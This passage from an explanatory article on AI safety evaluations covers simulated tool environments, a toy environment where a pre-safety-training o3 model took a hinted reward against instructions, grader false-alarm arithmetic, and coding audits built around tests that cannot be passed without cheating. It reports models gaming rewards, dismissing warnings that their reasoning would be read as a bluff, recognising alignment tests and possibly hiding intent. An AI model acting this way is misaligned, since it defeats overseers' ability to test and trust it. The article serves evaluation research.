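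Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, rather than to changes in what people asked. An agent may call hundreds of tools, and letting an unreleased model use them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When this simulator had only basic information, a judge mistook its version of a session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the judge made that mistake 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected if it could not tell the sessions apart.

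However, the judge was GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might notice more. OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal a simulation based on real conversations, and that an environment may look realistic to one generation of models and artificial to the next.

### A test with nothing to disguise

The opposite approach is to make the environment so simple that nobody would ask whether it is real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes one that researchers used to study a version of OpenAI's o3 that had not yet had safety training. The model had to output a number. The prompt's instruction ruled out odd numbers, but the prompt also hinted that an odd number would earn a reward. The researchers measured how often the model followed the hint.

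In such a small environment, they could change one detail at a time:

- The model followed the hint when the prompt called the number to be maximised a reward, and increasingly when it was a score or grade, but not when the label was "cost" or "loss".
- It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned and that the researchers didn't want it.
- It sometimes did so after a warning that people would read its reasoning, which it explained away as a bluff.

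Versions of the model from late in training followed the hint more often than early ones. Both had the same task, so the difference must come from training, and disguising the test better wouldn't have made this comparison clearer. In other environments, the model often correctly identified an alignment test and misbehaved anyway, which counts against the simple explanation that it behaves well when it recognizes a test.

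The finished o3 followed the hint less often, and participants in the discussion of the results disagree about why. One thinks safety training mostly gave the model better reasons to behave. Another thinks it partly taught the model to recognise traps, and would bet that o3 relies heavily on recognising them even in the toy environment. So a model can still reason about what its examiners want when there is no question of whether the situation is real. The experiment also doesn't measure how often either version would cheat in real work.

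### Realism against known answers

In the toy environment, an odd number always means that the model followed the hint, but in a real conversation somebody has to judge whether the model misbehaved. Wrong judgments can reverse a ranking even if the model never detects a test.

Suppose two models each answer 100,000 real messages. Model A misbehaves 100 times and model B 50 times, and a grader catches 90% of these cases. It also wrongly flags 2 in every 1,000 of A's good answers and 3 in every 1,000 of B's, perhaps because of B's style. A gets about 90 + 200 = 290 flags and B about 45 + 300 = 345, so B looks worse even though it misbehaves half as often. The rarer the misbehaviour, the more the ranking depends on the grader's false alarms. People can check a sample of the flags, but some kinds of deception are hard to recognise without knowing what the model intended. Williams and colleagues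 rely on the models' written reasoning to identify intent, and warn that future models may not reveal their intentions in that reasoning.

Real material also contains few examples of rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Two training methods could both show no failures even if one made the failure ten times as likely. A designer who builds a situation to provoke the failure can compare the methods with far fewer trials, but the models are then more likely to recognise the test.

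Kissane and colleagues' coding audits combine the two approaches by placing a test that cannot be passed without cheating in real code. Cheating is then easy to identify, and the real code makes the audit harder for the model to recognise. This works for a failing test because programmers encounter failing tests every day, but it worked much less well for the shutdown scenario, where the part the researchers needed to control looked artificial.
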